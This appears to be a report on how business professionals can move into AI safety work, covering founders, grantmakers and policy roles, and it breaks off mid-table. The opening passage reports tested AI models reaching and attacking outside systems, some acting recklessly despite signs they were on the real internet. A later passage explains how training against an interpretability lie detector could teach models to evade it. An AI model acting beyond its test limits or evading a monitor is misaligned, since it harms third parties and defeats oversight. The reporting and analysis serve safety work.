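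Meta disclosed its own incident in August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access. Irregular replied that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed. Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026), but it doesn't appear to have published one. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked about matters that Meta can't leave to a contractor, including how it detects unusual behaviour and who approves tests with weaker safeguards.

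Irregular was also testing OpenAI's models, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that they had reached outside systems too. When competitors share a supplier, one mistake can affect them all. It is still unclear how often models did this. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record criticised Irregular for not giving the total number of incidents.

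Both companies have changed their procedures. Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the network is closed, give the model explicit limits, and monitor it continuously so that they can stop the test. Irregular intends to agree the set-up and assumptions of each test with its customers in writing, and to recheck names and settings before each run. It has also created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security.

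Someone who has managed suppliers in aviation or construction would find much of this familiar. They might have asked who was responsible for checking the network and when that person had last checked it. Monitoring the tests is more technical. The models were supposed to be attacking something in every advanced simulation, so ordinary security software would raise constant alarms, but Irregular found incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of these simulations.

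These incidents weren't purely operational failures. In July, Anthropic called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. In September it withdrew part of that claim, having found that some models had acted recklessly or explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the networks had been closed as intended. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

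The case also doesn't show that hiring more people from business would have prevented the harm, because Anthropic and Meta already employ many experienced managers. Each company seems to have lacked a named person whose job was to check the contractor's network and who had the authority to delay a test until it was safe.

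## Founding companies and nonprofits

A founder has to find the purpose, funders and staff that a manager inherits when joining an existing organisation. Some people in AI safety believe the field has too few founders, and someone who has already built a company may seem like the obvious candidate.

### The argument for more founders

Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that the field needed more organisations. He had recently started one, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. He thought existing organisations were turning away people who could do useful work and weren't growing fast enough to absorb them. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one includes those who would need up to six months and decent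 mentoring. He acknowledged that he had no solid method for estimating this.

Hobbhahn also thought that little would be lost if a new organisation failed. Most of its hires would otherwise have done no safety work, and they could then apply elsewhere with more experience. Working alone on a grant was a poor alternative, especially for people with families or established careers, who seldom want to take the risk.

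In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field gives researchers more status and often more pay than founders, so people who could start organisations do research instead. He also suspected that the sceptical, risk-averse people who worry most about AI seldom enjoy courting investors. He reported that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who found work in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. If both rates held for three years, the number of applicants per working researcher would triple (1.8³ / 1.25³ ≈ 3).

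These growth rates show that interest is rising faster than employment, but the cause could just as easily be a lack of money or supervisors as a lack of founders. Kidd described the post as "hot takes" and noted his conflict of interest as a founder.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid data on a founder shortage. It offers only a guess that people start somewhere in the low tens of organisations each year, and that perhaps a few of these have much effect. It also cites evidence against a shortage from MATS, where about 10% of pre-2025 alumni have founded an AI safety organisation, a high share for a research programme. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) write in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* that a lack of organisations is at least partly holding the field back. But they compiled these resources largely because Kidd suggested it, so their view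 is hardly independent support.

Another argument against founding a small organisation is that the field already has many. Five nonprofits with eight staff each need five boards, payrolls and sets of grant applications, while one with 40 staff needs only one of each. Hobbhahn agreed that it is normally wiser to join an existing organisation and help it grow, but he thought the circumstances weren't normal because so many good applicants had no organisation to join.

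That reply works for a young researcher whom nobody will hire, but it is less convincing for an experienced operations director, because an existing organisation may need the director to expand and hire the researcher. The director should probably found an organisation only if they have a specific project that existing ones have refused or would do badly.

### From an idea to an organisation

A business founder looks for a problem that people will pay to solve, while an AI safety founder needs an important problem that nobody else is about to solve. Finding one requires knowing what the AI companies and other nonprofits are planning. If another group solves the problem first, a nonprofit doesn't lose sales as a company would, and its founder should be pleased, but the founder will have spent a year on something that was going to happen anyway. Hobbhahn didn't think a new research group needed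 an original idea at the start, because it could spend its first year repeating other people's experiments or taking on projects that established groups wanted to hand over.

Founders of companies learn early that people who praise a product may not buy it. Demand is harder to judge when a service is free, because users have little reason to turn it down. The founder can instead ask users for something they would not give lightly, such as an afternoon of a researcher's time every week or access to private data.

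An organization's legal form affects who can fund it. A company can sell shares, but some grantmakers won't fund companies. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, turned down the start-up Coordinal because it had applied as a for-profit. A nonprofit can receive grants but has no owners, so its founder can't sell it, and its board can usually dismiss the founder. A founder who isn't ready to choose can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives grants on a project's behalf and handles its accounts. This suits Hobbhahn's advice to start with two to five people and see after six months whether they work well together.

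Investors and grantmakers ask different questions. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail, so they look for the few that could become enormously valuable, and a useful service with modest profits won't interest them. A grantmaker wants to know how much good the money would do. One way to answer is:

cost per extra hour saved = cost / (hours saved if it works × chance it works × chance nobody else builds it)

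Suppose a $90,000 tool would save safety researchers 10,000 hours if it worked, and has a 30% chance of working. (All these figures are invented.) If there is a 50% chance that nobody else would build it, the expected saving is 1,500 hours, at $60 each. If that chance is only 10%, the saving falls to 300 hours, at $300 each, and it would be cheaper to hire another researcher. A business founder is used to estimating how much time a tool would save and how likely it is to work. It is much harder for a newcomer to judge whether someone else would build it.

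Experience also helps with early hires. Someone who has founded a company will know to agree in writing what happens if a co-founder leaves. But a founder with a sales background can't easily tell how good a research director is. Hobbhahn expected to struggle to find operations staff for Apollo but found plenty of good ones. He thought people who could both build an organisation and steer its research were much rarer, so a business founder has good reason to look for a scientific partner before doing anything else.

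A company without customers eventually runs out of money, but a nonprofit can carry on for years as long as one funder likes it. A nonprofit's founder therefore needs to decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, a founder building a research tool could promise to close the project if fewer than five teams use it weekly after six months.

### Coordinal, a start-up that closed

Ronak Mehta, the founder of Coordinal, published a frank account of its failure in May 2026. He was a researcher and engineer by background, with a doctorate in machine learning, a year at an AI start-up and a MATS fellowship.

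Coordinal aimed to automate safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and the software would write the code, run it on rented computers and return a report with a record of every step. Mehta reasoned that AI was going to speed up research in any case, and he wanted safety research to benefit early.

He and his co-founder, Jacques Thibodeau, spent most of the first half of 2025 building demonstrations and applying for grants. None of the large funders they approached agreed to fund them. In April an investor who had previously turned them down invested $125,000 in exchange for a right to future shares. Mehta says more than half of a sum like that goes to computing and contractors. The rest would have paid each founder at most about $5,200 a month for half a year, in one of the most expensive regions in the world. Hobbhahn had suggested between $100,000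 and $300,000 per person for a new group's first year, or at least $200,000 for two people.

Over the next few months the pair ran workshops, built two products and joined an accelerator. They split up in October. Mehta found another co-founder in November, and they split up in January.

In early 2026 Mehta made a final attempt to show that the system worked. He ran it on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, where a score of 1 matches METR's own reference solution. He reports that the average score, excluding outliers, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 over a month, at a cost of about $30,000. But a friend he showed the product to couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million to continue, and in April it declined, citing too little research experience.

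Some of what went wrong is common in product development. Mehta had designed the software for himself, kept adding to it and shown it to almost nobody. He was also working as an organisation-builder, a research engineer and a cloud engineer at once. A co-founder with product experience might have shown a rough version to ten researchers in the first month and learned how confusing it was.

Business experience would have helped less with Coordinal's other problem, which was that large AI companies kept releasing tools that did the same things as its own. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made one of Mehta's early systems redundant. When Coordinal Research first asked for money, it listed four ways the project might fail, including high computing costs and researchers' reluctance to use the tools, but not competition from AI companies. Rapid advances in language models also contributed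 to the failure of an earlier alignment start-up, according to its founder, who left a software job to work on AI safety after 2021.

Mehta also regretted refusing to estimate how much his work would reduce the risk from AI. He had thought such numbers were meaningless, and a reader agreed, replying that invented figures are too imprecise to guide decisions. Mehta answered that one potential funder had turned him down specifically because he hadn't given an estimate, and that giving one would probably have been a worthwhile compromise.

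He is now pessimistic about starting organisations under current funding conditions. Coefficient has sharply increased its giving since it rejected him, so money may be easier to find. But if a funder considered someone with a doctorate in machine learning too inexperienced in research, a founder from retail or finance would need a well-regarded scientist on the team to get a similar project funded.

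### Incubators

Mehta had started in a programme run by Catalyze Impact, an incubator that helps people found AI safety organisations. It accepts individuals as well as teams, including people who don't yet have an idea, and puts a lot of effort into matching co-founders. Mehta's first partnership there ended after a few months, and he then teamed up with Thibodeau, who had also come through the programme.

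Three other incubators focus on AI safety. Constellation's incubator accepts both people without an idea and early-stage organisations. Halcyon Futures is both a nonprofit and a venture fund, so it can help create a project and then fund it with a grant or an investment. Seldon Lab runs an accelerator for start-ups that work on the risks of advanced AI. Founders can also apply to general programmes such as Y Combinator, which, according to Kidd, has funded several AI security and interpretability companies.

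There is very little public evidence about what happens to these ventures. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* leaves open how many new organisations survive. Coordinal's failure is documented in unusual detail, but most start-ups fail, so one failure is weak evidence about Catalyze. A prospective founder could ask an incubator how many of its ventures from two years ago still employ anyone, how many have raised money elsewhere, and how many had a founder from outside research.

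The last question matters because incubators and funders usually want founders who already have some credibility in the field. According to the same review, people mostly earn this credibility through research careers, which leaves out many of those with the most experience building organisations. Co-founder matching could help if incubators admit business people.

### Goodfire, a second company

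In 2024, Eric Ho co-founded Goodfire, whose interpretability software lets customers examine and change what happens inside an AI model. He had previously founded RippleMatch, a recruiting start-up backed by Goldman Sachs (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* calls him RippleMatch's co-founder and chief technology officer, while Contrary Research says he was its chief executive.

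Ho brought RippleMatch's first engineer, Dan Balsam, who had helped its product grow to millions of users. The third founder, Tom McGrath, had started the interpretability team at DeepMind. Goodfire therefore had people who knew how to build a company and a scientist whom other researchers respected. It raised money quickly:

| Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7M | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
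| April 2025 | $50M | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | $150M | B Capital |

The last round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Anthropic joined the second round, and Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Ho's earlier company, RippleMatch, clearly helped with at least one investor, Work-Bench, which had backed him there and had known him for more than eight years.

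Goodfire's contribution to safety is harder to judge. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* says that the company halved the rate at which a language model made things up, and found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model. Both are the company's own claims, and the second concerns medicine rather than safety.

In October 2026 a Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, published a result that bears more directly on whether people can understand AI models. He examined 500 randomly chosen neurons, the small units that make up a network, in an old language model called GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he thinks about 70% have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda doubted that such explanations could ever be complete, because a neuron with a harmless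 meaning might be dangerous in combination with others. Nobody yet knows whether the method works on the much larger models that companies sell today.

Goodfire's history fits the research on founders, which suggests that people who know the industry do better, because McGrath knew the science and Ho and Balsam knew start-ups. But Goodfire is one successful company, so its history can't show how often experienced founders fail. Interpretability had also become fashionable with investors, which may have helped.

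### What customers will pay for

Commercial safety companies can drift towards whatever sells. Mehta noticed this at the accelerator he joined in September 2025, where the founders working on AI safety found they had to give up much of their original purpose to attract strong investment. Most of the safety work investors would fund was security software that sits between a company and the AI models it uses. Such software may be useful, but a bank that wants to stop customer data from leaking has no particular reason to pay for research on whether future models will deceive their developers.

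Goodfire's critics fear that AI companies will pay for training methods that ruin interpretability as a safety test. One of the company's main aims is "intentional design", which Goodfire describes as breaking a model into parts with understandable meanings, predicting what the model would learn from each piece of data, and intervening in training to change what it learns.

Suppose a tool that reads a model's internal activity catches 90 of every 100 lies. If a developer trains the model until the tool finds no lies, the model may still tell the kinds of lies the tool misses, and may learn to tell more of them. The developer then can't know whether a good score means the model is honest. Critics therefore want to keep interpretability tools out of training.

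Someone from Goodfire replied that they would use such methods in a risky setting, such as training a leading model, only if there were a strong solution to this problem. One critic said this changed their view considerably and supported research on how large the effect is. But they still found Goodfire hard to trust because of its commercial focus and because, they claimed, it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. One person thought the method was crucial to Goodfire's sales, while another had seen no work for a real customer that involved it.

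A safety product can also speed up AI development. A model that makes fewer things up is safer in a hospital but easier to sell. Better tools for finding faults also help developers build the next model faster. Coordinal planned to reduce this danger by giving only vetted alignment researchers access to its system. The restriction made sense for safety, but it left the company with perhaps a few hundred possible users, and few investors would find such a small market attractive.

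Supporters reply that revenue lets a company grow without depending on one large donor. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, Thibodeau (2025) hoped that a start-up would bring in more money to hire safety researchers. AE Studio's consultancy has done something similar. Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds, more than most AI safety nonprofits could expect to raise in the same time.

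Selling to AI companies may also bring access to their models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will study models during training and look for unexpected behaviour. But METR, a nonprofit, is also one of the four, so a group doesn't need to be a commercial firm to get this kind of access.

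The access is also narrower than it first appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have access much like an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement didn't fulfil Altman's promise.

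Goodfire's role is closer to that of a supplier than an independent critic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. This could be the quickest way to fix a dangerous model, because the people who train it will hear about its faults directly. But a company that hopes to sell to OpenAI for years has a reason to describe the faults in OpenAI's models gently in public.

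According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire while trying to understand security breaches that OpenAI's models had caused. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report, says that Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its tools to several developers. This commercial choice probably also helped safety, since OpenAI's competitors can still use the tools. Founders can't count on commercial interests and safety aligning, and they have the best chance of protecting a company's original purpose if they tell investors, before taking any money, which customers and kinds of work the company will refuse.

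## Making grants

When Coefficient Giving declined to fund Coordinal, someone there had to judge whether Mehta could do what he promised. Grantmakers decide how to use other people's money, as fund managers and finance directors do, so the job looks like a natural move for someone from business.

### From first contact to renewal

Julian Hazell spent two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team before moving to the Astralis Foundation. His *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) describes two ways to find projects worth funding. In passive grantmaking, applicants send proposals and the grantmaker assesses them. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker works out what the field lacks and then looks for someone to build it. Venture investors also look for founders, but they write the plan themselves less often than active grantmakers do.

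In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel of Coefficient's technical team describes a request from a researcher, Jason Gross, for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel urged him to think bigger, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should, and they say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A good investor might have encouraged them in the same way, but most finance directors are more used to holding budget requests down.

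The investigation comes next. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the grantmaker usually has an initial conversation and sends a short note to senior staff, who decide whether the idea deserves in-depth research. The grantmaker then examines both the plan and the people. Much of the information comes from the applicants, who have reason to make themselves look good, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) describes a composite of several real cases, in which an applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get on with their new team. Investors regularly have to decide whether to back someone with a record like this. A finance director does so less often, because the people asking for money are colleagues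 whose record the company already knows.

AI safety grantmaking differs most from business in how people estimate the effect of their spending. A company can forecast the revenue from a new warehouse. In global health, Coefficient aims for each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, but 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient doesn't apply this measure to AI safety. AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants. They use calculations only for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass.

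The grantmaker then writes a recommendation for someone with less time and less knowledge of the project, much as a manager writes a business case for a board. The grantmaker can recommend funding only part of the plan, or releasing the second half of the money when the grantee reaches a milestone. Approval can be quick. For a typical grant, Coefficient Giving now requires active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

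After the money arrives, the grantmaker and grantee talk anywhere from once a year to every other week. According to an older description of the process by Open Philanthropy, these informal conversations replace formal reports for most grants. This would seem lax to a manager used to explaining budget variances every month. When a renewable grant ends, the grantmaker investigates again, with more attention to what the grantee has achieved. If Coefficient Giving decides not to renew, it often pays for one more year at the same level so that the organisation can adjust.

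Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they had tried to warn a grantee about poor results, but the grantee was still shocked when the funding stopped. Anyone who has handled a few difficult performance reviews should be better at making such warnings clear.

### How many people do this work

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, and that together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles raised the figure to 70 to 90.

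Newer staff lists suggest the teams have grown. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund counted 43 people working on grants in Coefficient's AI-focused teams and ten in Longview Philanthropy's AI programme. The 53 people at these two funders alone would come close to the top of Hazell's narrower range, although the lists probably include some managers and support staff whom he left out.

Growth figures for grantmaking teams can make the number of people working on AI grants seem larger than it is. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, but Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says that six of the ten worked on AI and four on nuclear weapons. Coefficient's technical team tripled in the year to November 2025, but still had only three people investigating grants. They were on course to give away more than $140 million that year,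 or about $47 million per person.

Part-time work complicates the count further. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and Lightcone Commons, a new platform that advises several donors, has confirmed fifteen part-time evaluators. Neither Hazell's estimate nor the staff lists show how many hours these people work.

### Whether staff time is the limit

Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have deserved funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Mendel wrote that if Coefficient was neglecting an area, there was a good chance that it lacked the capacity to think about that area or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads another Coefficient team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants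 in the first year. He argued that without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

All three were recruiting or encouraging people to apply, and their readers raised good objections. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient couldn't give them the money. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions after a month or two of part-time work. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations want to rely less on Coefficient, some would spend the extra money on work below Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for someone to investigate them.

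Another reader calculated that if about 1,400 people worked in AI safety and 50 of them were grantmakers, each grantmaker had only 28 people to look after, and that many of those worked at companies or in government and needed no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of people who could work in the field if funded was more relevant. Creating new organisations takes far more time per dollar than renewing old grants, and Coefficient wanted its new staff to work on creating them.

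The case for more grantmakers depends heavily on whether active grantmaking works, and one sceptical reader wanted much more evidence that it does before joining. Theorem is an encouraging example. So is a policy fellowship that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy launched after Hazell suggested it, although the institute had already considered the idea. But grantmakers chose which successes to describe, and none of the funders seems to have published how many organisations it tried to create, how many failed, or how many would have existed anyway.

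Coefficient has also increased its giving faster than its staff by shortening investigations, removing some approvals and making much larger grants. More than half of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A grant of that size doesn't take 160 times as much work as a grant of $1 million. Dollars per grantmaker is therefore a poor measure of capacity, since a team can give away large sums and still leave small and unfamiliar proposals unread.

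In September 2026, Coefficient still called staff time its main constraint, but its careers page listed no open jobs by mid-October, and Longview had none by November. Earlier that year, Muehlhauser's team had extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. An applicant then posted a rejection email for the same jobs, which put the number of applications at more than 1,500. Muehlhauser explained that many hiring rounds end with too few candidates above Coefficient's standard, and that managers have little time to train people. Readers asked why Coefficient didn't lower the standard or hire more managers. That is a reasonable question if each empty post really leaves $30 million unspent, and a vague reference to "fit" doesn't answer it.

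### The dispute over experience

80,000 Hours thinks it is hard to get hired as a grantmaker without both AI safety knowledge and professional experience, though strong expertise in a related area can make up for a weaker safety background. It quotes Ollie Rodriguez, formerly of Longview, who calls grantmaking "more like a skill than a path". On this view, people should first spend years doing or managing the kind of work they will later fund.

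Some of the funders' own hires, however, suggest that grantmakers don't need long experience. Hazell's first full-time AI safety job after graduate school was at Coefficient, and he took it partly because he needed to pay the rent. Muehlhauser says that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, and names four colleagues who began that way and contributed to strategy within 18 months. He also says they "moved tons of money", which shows that their seniors trusted them but not that the grants were good. Mendel thinks that even junior grantmakers can shape Coefficient's technical strategy, though he had already worked as a research scientist at Apollo Research.

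Hazell and Muehlhauser both say that senior people are harder to find, and that funders, like research teams, are short of people to manage beginners. An experienced manager might therefore be more useful to a funder leading a team than working as another investigator, if they can learn enough about the grants to supervise the work.

*An Activist View of AI Governance* claims that the main funders neglect advocacy because they employ mostly academic researchers, and that they should hire many more people with political experience. It also calls their methods too informal and recommends recruiting from mainstream philanthropy.

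*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports three replies from an unnamed grantmaker who works on AI governance. The first is that moving a senior person into grantmaking takes them away from other valuable work. The second is that funders, like other employers, have to choose between commitment and experience, and experienced outsiders don't always do well. The third is that people learn less from practical experience than critics suppose, because feedback in policy work is weak and slow, and advocates often disagree about which of their actions helped.

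That last reply is partly right. A lobbyist may never learn whether a law made a disaster less likely, but learns within weeks whether an office returns calls, whether a draft bill finds a sponsor, and whether a think tank's director annoys the people they need to persuade. Those facts help a grantmaker judge whether an applicant can carry out a plan, though not whether the plan is worth carrying out. The person making the argument, who entered grantmaking early in their own career, cites weak feedback as a reason to prefer people with less experience. That is an odd reason, because grantmakers have the same problem and are one step further from the events.

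Funders seem to be moving somewhat towards the critics' view. In its June 2026 advertisement for a *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, Longview asked for people who had worked in government, political campaigns, national security or similar areas, and offered a base salary of $120,000 to $240,000 or more. It considered candidates at every level of seniority and gave more weight to what they could learn in three to six months than to what they already knew. Coefficient has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. A funder with enough old grants could test whether the critics are right by having outsiders grade the results blind.

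### What investors bring

80,000 Hours lists experience as a venture investor, manager or recruiter among the backgrounds that help. The most transferable skill is probably due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money. A careful investor calls people who aren't on the applicant's list of references, reads the contracts, and asks why other investors declined. Asking why others declined is valuable because many proposals still looking for money were turned down by other funders for good reasons. Thorough checks would also have helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which withdrew a recommendation in October 2026, three days after announcing it, when it learned of public statements by the recipient.

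Investors also have experience judging founders and tolerating failure. Coefficient's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project with no permanent full-time staff. Venture investors routinely make bets like this, though a cautious budget committee would probably have refused. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, also uses terms from start-up finance, offering "pre-seed" grants of $200,000 to $2 million and "seed" grants of up to $20 million.

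People from finance already run some funds. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It has made more than 150 grants with roughly one full-time staff member. The German technology investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to a fund that backs individuals and young organisations. These funds do not yet show how well investors choose grants.

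Grantmaking differs from investing after the money has been paid out. When a start-up raises a second round, investors risking their own funds set a price on it, but a second funder that supports a nonprofit may simply be trusting the first funder's judgement. Theorem did get a high valuation, but that reflects what investors think they can earn from it and is little evidence of how much safer it will make AI.

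Grants have no exit, the sale or stock market listing that shows an investor how well an investment did. Coefficient does buy shares in some companies, but by default it donates them to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its AI policy funding stays independent of how well those companies do. A former investor will have to learn from slower and more ambiguous signs, such as whether other researchers build on a grantee's work.

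A grant can also do harm worth more than the money spent, whereas an investor in a failed company normally loses no more than the amount invested. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million each, and the results could be valued in dollars. One does $30 million worth of good, two do $5 million each, and seven achieve nothing. Despite the seven failures, the grants return $4 for every dollar spent. But if one of the seven does $20 million worth of harm, the return falls to $2. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. One of Muehlhauser's readers thought that Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. Newcomers who treat every failure as harmless could do real damage, so they need colleagues who know how projects in this field go wrong.

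Mendel says that on large grants he often works with a generalist, who checks things like whether the organisation has a healthy board while he assesses the research. A newcomer who had been an investor or finance director could do the generalist's work competently within weeks, and would hear a specialist's reasons for backing or rejecting the research on each grant.

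## Government and policy work

A funder such as Coefficient Giving can approve a large grant quickly because its staff answer to only a few people. An official who wants to spend public money needs legal authority, an agreed budget, and a minister or agency head willing to defend the decision. People who move from business into policy have to get used to these constraints, though some policy jobs are much closer to business than others.

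### Six jobs and one law

Suppose a legislature is considering a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the government. A legislative adviser, who works for a politician or a committee, reads the draft, meets the companies and campaigners who want to change it, and writes amendments, sometimes with a vote only days away. A think-tank researcher has more time and might study how airlines report accidents, then publish a recommendation. An advocate works towards a particular result by looking for a sponsor, counting likely votes and recruiting allies.

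If a law passes that requires AI companies to submit reports, a civil servant works out who will receive them, how quickly companies must send them, and what to do when a company refuses. A manager in a public AI institute hires people who can understand the reports. A policy lead at an AI company, who may have lobbied for or against the law, turns it into an internal procedure.

The table lists the business experience that is likely to help in each job. The matches are judgements, because no survey has compared these jobs in this way.

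| Job | Business experience that helps | What a newcomer has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | Running projects, budgets and suppliers | Legal powers, spending rules, how to serve ministers of any party |
| Legislative adviser | Briefing busy executives, negotiating wording | Parliamentary procedure, legal drafting, party politics |
| Think-tank researcher | Knowing how companies react to rules | Research methods, existing law, who might use the findings |
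| Advocate | Selling, negotiating, managing stakeholders | How coalitions form, lobbying rules, political timing |
| Manager in a public AI institute | Hiring, delivery, managing specialists | Public pay and procurement, security rules, how AI testing works |
| Policy lead in a company | Getting departments to agree, explaining technical matters | How regulators think, what the company's models can do |

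Business negotiation skills carry over only in part to policy work. A sales director can drop a difficult customer, but an advocate has to work with whoever sits on the committee and may need a current opponent's vote next year. MATS found in its late-2025 interviews that successful policy candidates could build relationships with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating processes. Candidates who lacked these skills struggled even if they were strong analysts.

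Much of the work is explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. A product manager who has told a board why a launch failed has practised this. But a manager who doesn't understand the AI system may give a clear explanation that is wrong, and the politician who relies on it probably won't notice.

Most business people are less familiar with how governments make rules. In the United States, Congress often passes a law that leaves the details to an agency. The agency publishes a draft rule, invites and considers public comments, and issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, which the Parliament and the member countries' governments amend and must agree on. Unlike a company, which can do anything the law doesn't forbid, an agency needs legal authority to act. A former executive may therefore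 design an excellent inspection scheme that the agency has no power to run.

### What employers say is missing

MATS's interviewees said the main skills gap in governance hiring was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. The interviewees thought people could learn some of this, including how to judge political timing and get a decision through a bureaucracy, only by working in government.

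The leaders who answered the 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours seem to expect less. They thought general policy experience was important for AI policy jobs, but that one to three years was plenty. They defined it broadly, to include reading widely, building relationships, understanding legislation, responding to public consultations and doing legal work.

The two findings are compatible if a couple of years inside a government office is enough. They conflict if a person can meet the 80,000 Hours standard by reading at home, because MATS's interviewees said that reading alone doesn't work. For someone in mid-career, a lot depends on their previous job. A marketing director probably has none of the experience that the survey describes, but a regulatory affairs manager at a bank may already have it after years of responding to consultations, meeting officials and reading draft laws.

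Both findings come from small samples and are hard to check, because governance organisations publish almost nothing about their hiring. The most comprehensive post that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites on the subject is Sam Clarke's, from 2023. At that time, nonprofits, think tanks and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda, and some teams at companies wanted people who could help put policies into practice. Newer, unpublished data suggests a need for people who understand both technology and policy, and for experienced political operators.

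The three-year count of job advertisements includes 386 posts at public institutions, mostly in Britain and the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised 215 of them. About three-quarters of the posts at the other public institutions had a policy tag, compared with 39% at the institute, which advertised more often for researchers. Only 46 of the 386 posts, about 15 a year, combined policy with management.

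### An investor builds a government research team

The best-documented case of a business person in AI policy also comes from the AI Security Institute. In June 2023, the British government chose Ian Hogarth to chair its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which would study the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Hogarth had co-founded Songkick, a concert service, and the venture capital firm Plural. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* says that he had reportedly invested in more than 40 start-ups through Plural. He already knew the field well because he had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018 and held shares in several AI companies, including Anthropic.

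The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, gave Hogarth's commercial experience and his contacts in the AI sector as reasons for the appointment. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government modelled the Taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and gave it similar authority to make its own decisions quickly.

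Hogarth published regular progress reports, which he compared to a start-up's updates to its investors. When he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants, but only one researcher who worked on the most advanced AI. He chose to measure the Taskforce's progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience with such systems:

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience |
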